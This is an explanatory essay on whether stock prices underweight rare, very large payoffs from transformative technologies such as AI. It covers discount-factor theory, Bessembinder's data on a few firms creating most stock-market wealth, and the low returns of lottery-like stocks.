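# Do asset prices underweight the tail outcomes of transformative technologies?

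## What would it mean for a price to underweight a rare, very large outcome?

A share is a claim on part of whatever a company pays its owners in the future. Nobody knows how much that will be, so the investors who set the price have to average over many possible futures, including unlikely ones in which the company earns an enormous amount. These unlikely, very large gains form the right tail of the distribution of outcomes. They matter most for companies that work on transformative technologies, which change the growth rate or structure of a whole economy and not only one industry. Railways, electricity and the internet are the usual examples.

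Economists disagree about whether investors give rare, very large gains (the right tail) too little weight, too much, or about the right amount. The question matters beyond investing because central banks and researchers use market prices to gauge what investors expect. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), for example, look for investors' beliefs about AI in government bond prices in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* If share prices accurately reflected the odds of an AI breakthrough, forecasters could read the odds from them. How far that is possible depends on what goes into a price.

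### How a price averages over possible futures

*Empirical Asset Pricing* (Campbell, 2014), a survey of the research behind the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, builds the standard theory from an imaginary security called a contingent claim. It assumes that for each state *s* the world might be in next year, investors can buy a claim at price *q(s)* that pays one dollar if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. A share that pays *X(s)* in each state *s* has the same payoffs as a bundle of these claims, so the two must cost the same. Otherwise, a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference at no risk.

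Now let *π(s)* be the probability of state *s*, and define *M(s)* as *q(s)* divided by *π(s)*. Then

P = Σ q(s) × X(s) = Σ π(s) × M(s) × X(s) = E[M × payoff],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. *M* is the stochastic discount factor, the weight investors put on a dollar in each possible future. Campbell derives it from the choice an investor faces between spending today and saving for each state. The investor keeps buying claims on a state until one more dollar spent on them is worth as much as one more dollar spent today, and at that point

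M(s) = β × u′(C(s)) / u′(C₀).

Here *C₀* is consumption today, *C(s)* is consumption in state *s*, *u′* is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption, and *β* is a number slightly below one that reflects impatience. People with plenty gain little from an extra dollar, so *M* is low in states where investors would be rich and high in states where they would be poor. This is also why people pay more for fire insurance than it pays out on average. A safe asset that pays one dollar in every state costs E[M], so when the interest rate is zero, the average value of *M* is 1.

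### A firm with two futures

A hypothetical firm's shares have a 95% chance of being worth $100 next year and a 5% chance of being worth $10,000 because the firm makes a breakthrough. Their expected value is 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $10,000 = $595. If the interest rate is zero, investors who value a dollar equally in both outcomes would pay $595 for the shares today.

Suppose instead that they value a dollar in the breakthrough future half as much as the average dollar. A claim on one breakthrough dollar then costs 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. A sure dollar costs 1, so a claim on one dollar in the ordinary future costs the remaining 0.975. The firm's price is 0.975 × 100 + 0.025 × 10,000, or about 348. An observer who wrongly assumed that investors value every dollar equally would conclude that they think a breakthrough has a 2.5% chance. This 2.5% is the market-implied probability, also called the risk-neutral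 probability, which equals the believed probability times the relative value of a dollar in that future.

If investors value a dollar received in the breakthrough outcome at one and a half times an average dollar, the same steps give a price of about 843 and a market-implied probability of 7.5%. In both cases investors believe the probability is 5%.

Both weights are plausible. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises, at a rate set by relative risk aversion. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the weight is one half if investors consume about 43% more after a breakthrough than without one, and one and a half if they consume about 19% less.

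Investors could end up poorer after a breakthrough if its gains went mainly to new owners of capital, which economists call displacement risk. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes a quarter less. Founders and early backers hold much of the equity in AI firms, which the household cannot buy, so it bids up listed AI shares as partial insurance. The model assumes a risk aversion of 4, which makes a dollar after the breakthrough worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as a dollar without one. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and had AI agents write most of the paper. Its numbers are unmeasured assumptions that illustrate the mechanism.

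The weight can also fall to zero. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a financial payoff is worth nothing to investors if humanity has died out, and may be worth nothing if everyone can consume without limit. The market-implied probability of any future where the payoff is worth nothing is zero, however likely investors think that future is.

### Why beliefs cannot be read straight off a price

The Minneapolis Fed's *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities* gives market-implied probabilities, which its economists estimate from option prices, for events such as a 20% rise in the S&P 500 index of US shares over the coming year. The bank recommends them to policymakers because they include how valuable resources will be in each future, and a policymaker weighing costs against benefits needs that value as well as the odds. A forecaster who wants only the odds has to remove the value,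 since, as *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) notes, these probabilities are rescaled prices and need not match how often events happen.

Prices alone do not contain enough information to separate investors' beliefs about a breakthrough from the value they place on a dollar if it happens. In the example, a price of 348 fits a belief of 5% and a breakthrough dollar worth half the average, but also a belief of 2.5% and a dollar of average value, or a belief of 10% and a dollar worth a quarter of the average. Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014) show in *Misspecified Recovery* that the problem is general. With *n* possible states, an analyst has *n* prices of contingent claims from which to find *n* − 1 probabilities and *n* discount factors. The economist Stephen Ross had proposed a way to recover beliefs from prices alone. Borovička and colleagues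 prove that his method finds investors' true beliefs only under a special condition, which fails when shocks permanently change consumption. A transformative technology is such a shock, so the method is unreliable for forecasting breakthroughs.

The common workaround is to assume a discount factor. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) converts S&P 500 option prices into beliefs about the index one month ahead by assuming a fixed relative risk aversion. It sets risk aversion at the value that makes those beliefs correct on average. There are many months of outcomes to check against, but too few transformative technologies to calibrate beliefs about them in the same way.

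### Three reasons a price can look too low

The firm priced at 348 looks cheap next to an expected value of 595. Investors may think the probability of a breakthrough is 2.5% when it is 5%. They may have the probability right but place a low value on money in a future where they would already be rich. Or some of the gains may never reach shareholders. A breakthrough might create 10,000 of value, of which customers, workers, later competitors and the tax authorities take 4,950, leaving the owners 5,050. Economists use the term "value capture" for the share of an innovation's total benefit that reaches the owners of the firms behind it.

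| Reason for the price of 348 | Believed probability (true: 5%) | Value of a breakthrough dollar | Shareholders' payoff in a breakthrough | Average return to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | 2.5% | 1 | 10,000 | +71% |
| Low value of money in that future | 5% | 0.5 | 10,000 | +71% |
| Gains go to others | 5% | 1 | 5,050 | 0% |

Only the wrong probability is a mistake in the price. An investor who knows the right probability can profit from it and be fully compensated for any risk. If money has a low value in the breakthrough future, the buyer also earns 71% on average, but that high return fairly compensates for a gain that arrives when the buyer needs it least. If the gains go to others, the share was never worth 595 to anyone, and an outsider who thought it was confused the value of the technology with the value of the firm.

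A share's price depends on how much investors value future money, as well as on expected profits. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the textbook formula in which a share's price equals its dividend divided by a discount rate. Transformative AI might raise the discount rate by more than it raises future dividends, in which case expecting it would lower share prices. Which effect is larger depends on how readily people trade consumption now for consumption later, and economists disagree about how readily they do.

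### Skewness and the test of later returns

The example firm's payoff has positive skewness, meaning that a few very large gains pull the average (595) above the median (100). Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and about 4.1 for this firm. A buyer who pays 348 loses money 95 times in 100, even though the purchase is profitable on average.

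Because no single outcome can show whether the price was right, researchers look at average returns. They pick a trait that investors could observe at the time and that identifies shares exposed to the right tail. Each month they sort shares by that trait, form a portfolio of the exposed ones, and record its return over the following month. The abnormal return is the portfolio's average return minus the return that a stated model of risk predicts. It should be positive if investors underpriced the tail and negative if they overpriced it. If the true probability is 5% and a dollar is worth the same in every outcome, a buyer at 348 earns 71% on average and a buyer at 843 loses 29%.

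Choosing the shares in advance is essential, because very high returns on past winners, picked with hindsight, are compatible with any of the three answers. A buyer who paid 843 for a firm that happened to break through would have ended up with almost twelve times the investment, even though the price was far too high.

Averages are unreliable when large outcomes are rare. Among ten such firms with independent outcomes, there is about a 60% chance that none breaks through, and a researcher studying those ten would then conclude that investors had wildly overpaid. At a price of 348, it takes roughly 300 independent firms for the expected gain to be two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. If the firms all depend on the same technology, their outcomes are not independent, and 300 of them may provide little more evidence than one.

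A related method, the event study, follows prices around news. If investors judge the news correctly, Campbell explains, the price should move at once and not tend to drift afterwards, apart from any change in risk. A steady upward drift after good news suggests that investors reacted too little.

### Why every test also tests a model of risk

These methods grew out of research on market efficiency. In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama defined an efficient market as one whose prices "fully reflect" available information, but conceded, as Campbell recounts, that this definition was too general to test. Researchers can call a return abnormal only after stating what return investors should expect for bearing a given risk. Fama told the interviewer Walker, in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that nobody can claim prices reflect all information "unless you take a stance on what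 the price should be". Any test of efficiency is therefore also a test of the model of risk, and an odd result may mean that investors erred, that the model is wrong, or both. Fama writes in *My Life in Finance* that his 1970 review emphasised this point, known as the joint hypothesis problem.

The first two rows of the table show how much depends on the model. Both firms return 71% on average. A researcher who assumes that investors value all dollars equally will find an abnormal return of 71% in each case. The theory supplies a correction for risk:

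expected return − interest rate = −(1 + interest rate) × Cov(M, return).

Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities move together. It is strongly negative for a share that pays off when *M* is low. For the firm whose breakthrough dollars are worth half the average, the formula gives exactly 71%. A researcher with the right *M* would find no abnormal return, but a sample of years without a breakthrough contains no data on the value of *M* during one.

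Economists have not agreed on an *M* even for ordinary years. Campbell works through the best-known failure, the equity premium puzzle. If the stock market's average return above the interest rate is 0.4 times its standard deviation, the standard deviation of *M* must be at least 0.39. Consumption growth varies by only about one percentage point a year, so in the simplest model investors would need a relative risk aversion of about 40 to produce that much variation in *M*, compared with the 2 or 4 in the calculations above.

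Cochrane (2011), in *Discount Rates*, shows that a distorted probability is mathematically equivalent to a different discount rate, and concludes that arguing over "rational" and "behavioral" explanations in the abstract is pointless. Between 1947 and 2009, high US share prices relative to dividends preceded years of low returns, not faster dividend growth. Investors may have accepted less reward for risk in good times, or they may have been too optimistic. Cochrane proposes tying each explanation to data other than prices, such as consumption, and asking whether the theory could just as easily have predicted the opposite. Investor surveys are an obvious source of such data, but he warns that when people report what they "expect", their answers may already reflect how much they would mind each outcome.

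In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) propose measuring the gap between an AI share's price and its value in a model of future cash flows. A large gap may mean that the share is mispriced, or that the model leaves out growth opportunities or treats risk wrongly. Wang and Chen ask for several kinds of evidence before anyone uses the word "bubble".

Investors may give breakthroughs too little weight, too much weight or about the right weight, and each case implies a different pattern of returns. If they give too little, perhaps because they are slow to grasp what an invention can do, shares that stand to gain from a breakthrough would earn abnormally high returns. If they give too much, for instance through probability weighting, the tendency to give small chances more weight than they deserve, those shares would earn disappointing returns. The weight may also be about right.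 In theories of rare booms, which are infrequent, large increases in productivity, prices can be far from expected payoffs without any error, and returns would be abnormal only relative to a model that ignores such booms.

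## Does the concentration of stock market wealth in a few firms show that winners were underpriced?

A small number of firms produced nearly all the wealth that US shareholders have gained over the past century. One could argue from this that the market priced those firms too low when they were young, and so gave the right tail too little weight. Most of the figures behind this argument come from Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, who does not draw that conclusion from them.

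### What Bessembinder measured

Bessembinder (2018), in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, studied all 25,967 common stocks that traded on the main US exchanges between July 1926 and December 2016. He calculated each stock's lifetime return, assuming an investor bought it when it entered the data, reinvested every dividend and held it until it left the exchange or the sample ended. He compared this with the return over the same months on one-month Treasury bills, which are nearly risk-free loans to the US government.

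Of the stocks, 42.6% beat Treasury bills. The median lifetime return was −2.3% and the mean was over 18,000%. The most common lifetime return, rounded to the nearest 5%, was −100%. Half the stocks were listed for seven and a half years or less, and only 36 lasted the full ninety years.

A huge percentage return on a tiny firm makes few people rich, so Bessembinder also measured dollars. Each month he multiplied a firm's market value at the start of the month by the difference between its return and the Treasury bill return. He then added Treasury bill interest up to the end of the sample and summed over months:

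wealth created = Σ I(t−1) × [R(t) − Rf(t)] × FV(t,T)

Here *I* is the firm's market value, *R* its return, *Rf* the Treasury bill return, and *FV* the interest that accrues between month *t* and the final month *T*. By this measure General Motors created $425 billion in shareholder wealth, even though its shares were worth 61 cents each when it went bankrupt in 2009. Over the preceding decades it had paid more than $64 billion in dividends and also bought back shares, and its owners could invest that money elsewhere.

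The stock market created $34.8 trillion in wealth by the end of 2016. Ninety firms, about a third of 1% of all firms, accounted for half of it. The best 1,092 firms accounted for all of it, and the other 96% of firms together only matched Treasury bills.

*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extends the data to December 2025 and covers 29,754 stocks. The median lifetime return is now −6.9% and the mean is 30,621%. About 59% of firms earned their shareholders less than Treasury bills would have.

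| Period | Listed firms | Net wealth created | Firms that account for half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–2016 | 25,383 | $42.6 trillion | 89 |
| 2017–2025 | 7,820 | $48.4 trillion | 13 |
| 1926–2025 | 29,081 | $91.0 trillion | 46 |

The total for 1926–2016 is higher than in the 2018 study because the method adds nine more years of interest to the old gains.

According to Bessembinder's *Wealth Creation in the U.S. Public Stock Markets 1926 to 2019* (2020), technology firms created $9.0 trillion of the $47.4 trillion in wealth created up to 2019, or 19%, the largest share of any industry. Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon now exceed that share by themselves, with 21.4% of the century's $91 trillion. Nvidia alone accounts for 9.3% of the wealth created since 2016.

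The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, summarises a study of more than 64,000 stocks worldwide from 1991 to 2020, in which the best 2.4% of firms account for the entire net gain.

### How compounding produces a few huge winners

Bessembinder (2018) explains the pattern with a stock that either gains or loses 20% each period, with equal odds. After two periods it is up 44% a quarter of the time, down 4% half of the time, and down 36% a quarter of the time. The average return is zero, so the starting price was fair. Yet a buyer has a three-in-four chance of losing money, because gains compound while losses cannot exceed 100%.

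The same thing happens on a larger scale in the lognormal model, a standard description of share prices. It assumes that the logarithm of one plus a stock's yearly return follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, independently each year. Logarithms of returns add up over time, so after *T* years their sum is normal with mean *mT* and variance *σ²T*. Half of all stocks end above *mT*, which makes the median value of one dollar e^(mT). The mean is higher, because converting logarithms back into dollars stretches the good outcomes more than it shrinks the bad ones. For a normal variable with variance *s²*, this raises the average by a factor of e^(s²/2). Therefore

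mean ÷ median = e^(σ²T/2).

With a volatility of 50% a year over 30 years, the exponent is 0.25 × 30 / 2 = 3.75, so the mean outcome is about 43 times the median. If every stock had an expected return of 8% a year, a dollar invested in each would grow to about $10 on average, but the median stock would turn its dollar into 24 cents. To match the mean, a stock's log return has to be σ√T/2, or 1.37 standard deviations, above the median, and about 91% of stocks fall short. The best-performing 1% of stocks end up with roughly two thirds of all the money.

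Every stock in this calculation is fairly priced and has the same expected return. The assumed volatility is not extreme, since individual US stocks in the 2018 study had a monthly standard deviation of 18.1%, or about 63% a year.

Bessembinder (2021), in *Long-Run Stock Market Returns*, credits the economists Farago and Hjalmarsson with the probability theory behind these outcomes. In a conference interview published as *Can You Identify Winning Stocks in Advance?* (Lefkovitz, 2026), he said that researchers who have worked through the mathematics find that long-term skewness comes mainly from short-term volatility.

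The historical data fit that explanation. Small firms have more volatile shares, and over a decade only 36.6% of stocks in the smallest tenth by market value beat Treasury bills, compared with 70.5% in the largest tenth. Results also worsened as riskier companies listed. Of the stocks that entered the data between 1947 and 1956, 87% beat Treasury bills over their lifetimes, compared with fewer than 32% of those that entered between 1977 and 1986, when many young and unprofitable firms listed.

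### Where the simple model fails

Oh and Wachter (2018), in *Cross-sectional Skewness*, tested how much of the pattern the lognormal model can reproduce. They estimated its parameters from 16,087 US stocks with at least five years of returns and simulated 400 stock markets of 2,440 firms each. In the simulations, about half of all monthly returns beat Treasury bills, close to the 49% in the real data. The model's investors dislike risk and price every stock correctly, so most stocks can perform poorly without being mispriced.

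The model produces far fewer large one-month gains than the data contain. Monthly returns in the data have a skewness of 5.8, while the simulations averaged about 0.9 and none exceeded 1.3. Bessembinder suggests that technological breakthroughs, such as patent grants and successful clinical trials, might cause some of these gains. The gains show that good news often surprises investors, but they don't show that the stocks were underpriced, because a fair price would already include the chance of such news.

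Over long periods, by contrast, the lognormal model produces too much concentration. The top ten firms account for 72% of the total cumulative return in the data, but 99% in most of the simulations. In the model, the gap between any two firms follows a random walk, so it can grow without limit, and one firm eventually makes up almost the whole economy. Oh and Wachter tried to prevent this by having mature firms pay dividends and by making large firms less volatile, but the top ten firms still accounted for 99% in the typical simulation of the full market.

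Real stock market wealth is therefore less concentrated than this kind of luck would make it, so in this model 46 firms is not too few to be the result of chance.

Oh and Wachter also built an alternative model in which each firm's dividends make a large jump in about 2.5% of months. All economic growth in this model comes from these jumps, and prices correctly reflect them. The model can match the monthly skewness but produces too little concentration in the long run. Oh and Wachter suspect the truth lies between the two models.

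### Concentration does not depend on the price

Imagine 1,000 independent copies of the hypothetical firm from the previous section, which has a 5% chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth $100. On average, 50 of them break through. The 1,000 firms are then worth $595,000 in total, and the 50 winners account for 84% of it. That percentage is the same whether buyers originally paid $348, $595 or $843 per share, because the price doesn't affect what the firms turn out to be worth.

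Underpricing increases the net gains in Bessembinder's wealth measure and spreads them over more firms, which is the opposite of the concentration that the underpricing argument relies on. Suppose the interest rate is zero and buyers paid $348, well below the fair price of $595. Their net gain is $247,000 and each breakthrough firm contributes $9,652, so 26 firms account for all of it. If they paid $500, the net gain is only $95,000 and ten firms account for all of it. At the fair price, the net gain is zero, so a single winner contributes more than the total. A fall from 89 firms to 46 therefore does not indicate that investors have become worse at pricing winners.

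Over the century, the whole US market returned 10.1% a year and Treasury bills 3.3%. This large premium might be a reward for risk or a sign that shares in general were underpriced. Because investors earned it by holding the entire market, it doesn't show whether the firms in the right tail were especially underpriced. To show that they were, a researcher would need a way to recognise them beforehand.

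### Could anyone have picked the winners?

Bessembinder tried to forecast which stocks would have the best returns of the coming decade, using the stock market and accounting data available to academics. He told the conference audience that "there's essentially nothing there". A stock's market value relative to its accounting value did not reliably predict whether it would be among the best. The best stocks of a decade had rapidly growing incomes during that decade, but an investor would have had to forecast the growth. LeCompte, in *Behaviors and Characteristics of Top Stocks*, reports that firm characteristics explained less than 2% of the variation in next-decade performance in Bessembinder's data for 1950–2019. Yartseva (2025), in *The Alchemy of Multibagger Stocks*, also describes future winners as hard to identify from traditional measures such as cash flow and profitability.

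Klement notes in *Top of flop* that technology stocks made up 23% of the 200 best performers in each decade since 1950, more than their share of the market. The Irish Times' *Tech stocks more often losers than winners* reports from the same research that the industry has also ruined many investors. A volatile industry will have more than its share of both winners and losers, so technology's share of the winners does not show whether buyers paid too little for its stocks.

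*Underperformance of Concentrated Stock Positions* (Petajisto, 2023) measures the ten-year returns of US stocks relative to the market from 1926 to 2022, excluding the smallest companies. In business equipment and services, the group that contains firms such as Google and Amazon, the median stock trailed the market by 18.4%, while the mean stock beat it by 20.6%. Across all industries, the median was −7.9% and the mean about +21%. Technology-heavy firms thus had a worse median but almost the same mean, as one would expect if investors gave their right tail about the right weight. This is only a rough test, because the averages count every firm equally and are not adjusted for risk.

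Company size is another trait that anyone can observe, and the recent evidence on it suggests underpricing. Bessembinder says that the biggest firms have earned abnormally high returns in the last dozen years, but not in earlier decades. An investor could have done very well over those years by buying the largest companies, without any skill at picking winners. But the period is short and dominated by a handful of firms that benefited from related technologies, so it may amount to little more than a single observation. In Petajisto's much longer sample, average returns fall steeply among the largest stocks.

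Bessembinder does not know why concentration has accelerated. He thinks it plausible that the internet has created more markets in which one firm takes most of the business. The financial journalist Powell reports that the 2026 paper ends with the question of whether artificial intelligence will strengthen this tendency or let a larger number of specialised firms thrive.

### What happened after the winners had won

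Past success is also easy to observe. If investors consistently underestimated exceptional firms, those that had already done very well should have kept beating the market.

Petajisto ranked stocks each month by their return over the previous five years and tracked the top fifth over the next ten years. The median stock among these winners trailed the market by 17.8%, and 60% of them lagged it. The median winner underperformed in 93% of the starting months since the Second World War.

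The mean return matters more than the median for judging whether stocks were underpriced. Petajisto, in work funded by Morgan Stanley Investment Management, found that the mean return over the next ten years fell steadily as the past five-year return rose, so recent losers did better on average than recent winners. De Bondt and Thaler had documented such reversals in 1985. If anything, these reversals suggest that investors paid too much for recent success, though the losers may have earned more because they were riskier.

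Bessembinder (2021) instead defined winners as stocks that had risen to at least five times an earlier low. Among 25,775 US stocks traded between 1973 and 2020, he identified those that had done this one, two, three or four times. For firms worth at least $500 million, adjusted for inflation, when they first reached this milestone, he computed average returns relative to the market over the ten years after each milestone.

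| Value relative to earlier low | Share of the 3,615 firms that reached it | Later yearly return relative to the market, weighted by firm size | Same, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 100% | −0.25% | 1.79% |
| 25 times | 29.8% | 0.34% | 1.75% |
| 125 times | 9.7% | −0.74% | 1.38% |
| 625 times | 2.4% | 1.61% | −0.14% |

Bessembinder concludes that these winners showed little or no abnormal performance afterwards, which he takes as evidence against both long-run momentum and systematic overvaluation. The equal-weighted figures are somewhat positive, but they leave out the cost of the monthly trading needed to keep the weights equal. The last row is based on only 88 firms.

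In the full sample, about 29% of stocks that had risen fivefold did so again, and the proportion stayed close to that after each further fivefold rise. This is not surprising, and it need not mean that great firms stay great. Even a price that moves like a fair gamble, with no average growth, can have up to a one in five chance of eventually rising fivefold, and stock prices do grow on average.

Petajisto's and Bessembinder's results differ on whether recent winners are overpriced or fairly priced. Petajisto looks at gains made within five years, while a stock in Bessembinder's sample could take decades to reach a milestone, which may explain part of the difference. Neither finds that winners were underpriced once their success was visible. These tests cannot show whether the same firms were underpriced earlier, before anyone could identify them as winners.

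### The case for patient investors

Long-term growth investors draw a more optimistic lesson from the same data. TheFinance.sg's *A Tiny Number of Stocks Drive the Entire Gain* (2021) describes the 2018 study as the first academic basis for "running your winners", or holding on to successful shares because their gains can far outweigh the losses on failures. Bessembinder consults for the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which commissioned related research on global stocks.

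A fair price already allows for the chance of such gains, so winners were underpriced only if investors had a reason to pay too little. The strongest candidate is that few investors can bear to hold a stock through large losses. On average, the best-performing stocks of a decade fall by about a third at some point during that decade, and by more than half during the decade before. Apple and Amazon both lost around 90% after the internet bubble burst. Fund managers whose clients judge them every year may have to sell during these falls. If enough of them do, the price could drop below its fair value, and investors who are able to hold on would earn higher returns.

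Even a small underpricing would matter a great deal over many decades. The thirty stocks with the highest lifetime returns since 1926 earned a median of only 13% a year, but were listed for an average of 94 years. Over 94 years, 13% a year produces about eleven times as much money as the market's 10.1%. An advantage of three percentage points a year is hard to distinguish from luck in any one investor's record.

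Historical returns alone cannot confirm this argument. An investor who bought Amazon after its 90% fall could also have chosen many other internet companies that had fallen as far and never recovered. A proper test would need records, made before the gains came, of the firms that growth investors considered exceptional, including the choices that failed and those made by funds that later closed. Researchers could then compare the average return on those firms, over at least the following decade, with the return on equally risky firms that the investors had passed over. The investors' earnings forecasts for each company would also help. If the market had underestimated distant growth, the chosen firms should have earned more than other analysts predicted at the time.

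It would take too long to answer this question from fund returns alone. If a fund beats its benchmark by an average of two percentage points a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of ten points, it would take about 100 years for that advantage to be two standard errors above zero. Bessembinder recalled a similar estimate from work by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. He accepts that some people may be able to identify winners in advance, and wrote in 2018 that their gains could be large. But in an interview for Robeco's *Most stocks do not outperform treasury bills in the long run* (2020), he said that more people believe they are as talented as Warren Buffett than actually are.

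## Do investors overpay for shares that might pay off hugely?

Researchers have found that lottery stocks, which have a small chance of a very large gain and a poor typical outcome, earned unusually low returns. Investors could have identified these shares in advance. Their low returns are the strongest evidence that investors give the right tail too much weight. If investors also overpay for firms that might make a breakthrough, those firms' share prices overstate the odds of one. But most of the evidence covers small, speculative firms and their returns in the month after they are identified as lottery stocks.

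### How people overweight small probabilities

People buy both lottery tickets and insurance, although each costs more than it pays out on average. *Stocks as Lotteries* (Barberis and Huang, 2007) describes the same pattern in experiments. People prefer a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 to a certain $5, but they also prefer a certain loss of $5 to a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000. Both choices make sense if people act as though the 0.1% chance were larger.

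The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed a formula for this behaviour:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the true probability, *w(p)* is the weight a person gives it when making a choice, and *γ*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the distortion. If *γ* is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 0.61 for gains. For a 1% chance, p^γ is 0.0603 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.9939. Their sum, 1.0542, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.090, and 0.0603 divided by 1.090 is 0.055. People therefore treat a 1% chance as if it were about 5.5%.

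The distortion is proportionally larger for rarer events. A 5% chance counts as 13%, or 2.6 times its true probability, and a 0.1% chance counts as 1.4%, or 14 times its true probability. Above about 34%, people underweight probabilities instead, so an even chance counts as 42%. When a gamble has many possible outcomes, the formula applies to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, so people overweight the extremes but not every unlikely result in the middle.

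Barberis and Huang stress that these weights are not beliefs, since a person who prefers the 0.1% chance of $5,000 knows that the chance is 0.1%. A forecaster who inferred the odds from a price set by such people would get too high a number, even though those people all had the odds right.

### From the weights to a price

Suppose a ticket has a 1% chance of paying $10,000, so its average payoff is $100. A buyer who gave that chance a weight of 5.5% and cared about nothing else would pay up to $553, and at that price would lose 82% on average. The payoff is the same whatever the buyer pays, so a higher price means a lower return.

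Shares are more complicated, because investors own other assets and dislike losses. Barberis and Huang model investors who judge gains and losses on their total wealth over a year, feel a loss 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain, and overweight small probabilities with a *γ* of 0.65 for both gains and losses. These investors can buy the stock market, a safe asset that earns 2%, or a small security that pays 10 with a probability of 9% and otherwise nothing. The security's payoff is unrelated to the market's and averages 0.90, so a conventional investor would pay 0.90 / 1.02, or 0.882.

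A tiny holding of this security barely changes the chance of becoming rich, so the probability weights do not make it attractive. A large holding raises that chance. If an investor puts 8.6% as much into the security as into the stock market, winning adds about 84% of the value of the stock market holding. At a price of 0.882, every investor would want a large holding, and demand would exceed supply. The price rises to 0.925, where investors are indifferent between a large holding and none, so some buy it and the rest do not.

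The average payoff is still 0.90, so buyers lose 2.7% a year on average while the safe asset earns 2%. The overpricing is about 5%, much less than you would expect from the probability weights alone, which nearly double the 9% chance to 17%. Buyers have to put a lot of money into one risky asset for a chance at a fortune, and they want a discount for that.

In the same example, the overpricing disappears if *γ* is above 0.68, if investors feel losses more than 2.48 times as strongly as gains, or if the chance of winning is above 10.5%. Below 10.5%, the overpricing grows as the chance of winning falls. The model therefore predicts overpricing only for shares with extremely skewed payoffs, not for moderately skewed ones.

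Other theories also predict that investors overpay for lottery stocks. Investors may enjoy skewness, or they may hold wishful beliefs. In a model by Brunnermeier, Gollier and Parker, people choose to be optimistic because looking forward to a win is pleasant. Their mistaken beliefs would then make the market-implied probability too high. Researchers cannot use returns to tell these theories apart, because they all predict that lottery stocks do badly. Evidence about individuals is more informative. Dimmock et al. (2018) measured people's probability weighting and found that it helped explain who held undiversified portfolios and lottery-type stocks.

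### What lottery stocks went on to earn

Researchers first have to decide which shares might pay off hugely. A share's past skewness is a poor predictor of its future skewness. According to *Return Asymmetry and the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, the evidence on skewness and returns is mixed, and one earlier study found that skewness measured over the past year did not predict returns. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to forecast which shares might jump.

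Boyer, Mitton and Vorkink (2010), in *Expected Idiosyncratic Skewness*, used a statistical model to forecast each share's skewness from its past skewness and several other characteristics. The fifth of shares with the lowest forecast skewness earned 1.00% a month more than the fifth with the highest, after adjusting for exposure to the market, firm size and the ratio of accounting value to market value.

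Bali, Cakici and Whitelaw (2009), in *Maxing Out*, used a simpler signal: a share's highest daily return in the previous month. They sorted US shares into tenths on this measure every month from July 1962 to December 2005. With firms weighted by size, the top tenth earned 1.03% less than the bottom tenth over the following month. Adjusting for market risk, size, accounting value and recent price trends widened the gap to 1.18%. With firms weighted equally, the unadjusted gap was 0.65%, which is only marginally distinguishable from chance.

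The seven lowest tenths all earned between 1.00% and 1.16% a month, while the next three earned 0.86%, 0.52% and −0.02%. The shares in the top tenth had risen by an average of 24% on their best day. This fits Barberis and Huang's model, which predicts lower returns only for the most extreme shares.

These shares did offer a better chance of a big win, but buyers paid too much for it. About 35% of the shares in the top tenth were there again the next month, compared with the 10% expected at random. Their returns at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles were more than twice as high as those of the calmest shares.

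Conrad, Kapadia and Xing (2014), in *Death and jackpot*, tried to predict jackpots, which they defined as log returns of more than 100% over the next year, meaning the price rises to at least 2.7 times its starting level. According to *Cannonball Run*, an account of the study by Rice Business, part of the university where Xing teaches, jackpots were more likely for shares with high past skewness, high returns over the past year, fast sales growth and high volatility. Shares with a high predicted chance of a jackpot earned abnormally low returns. Firms likely to go bankrupt also tended to have a high chance of a jackpot, which may explain the older puzzle of why investors hold shares in failing companies despite their low returns.

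Options are a more extreme case. An out-of-the-money call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price above today's. It expires worthless unless the share rises past that price, but it can multiply in value if the share jumps. *Stock Options as Lotteries* (Boyer and Vorkink, 2014) sorted options on individual shares by the skewness an investor could have expected beforehand. The most skewed group's average returns were 10% to 50% a week lower than the least skewed group's, even after adjusting for risk.

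Recent research supports the idea that buyers want the upside. *Why Investors Chase “Lottery Stocks” That Consistently Underperform* (2025), a summary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes a study by Hailiang Chen, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Zhuozhen Peng of shares that decades of research predict will do badly. They analysed 1.7 million analyst reports and 140,000 articles from the investment site Seeking Alpha, and found that recommendations to buy these shares mostly emphasised a huge potential gain. Among the owners of such shares they surveyed, 64% of institutions and 81% of individuals gave "upside potential" as their main reason. Many hoped to find the next Amazon or Netflix. These buyers were thinking of long-term success, although the shares do badly over much shorter periods.

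### Why other investors do not correct the price

An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. BYU News, from Brigham Young University, compares short sellers to people who sell lottery tickets. But sellers of real lottery tickets know the size of the jackpot and can sell thousands of tickets to cover it.

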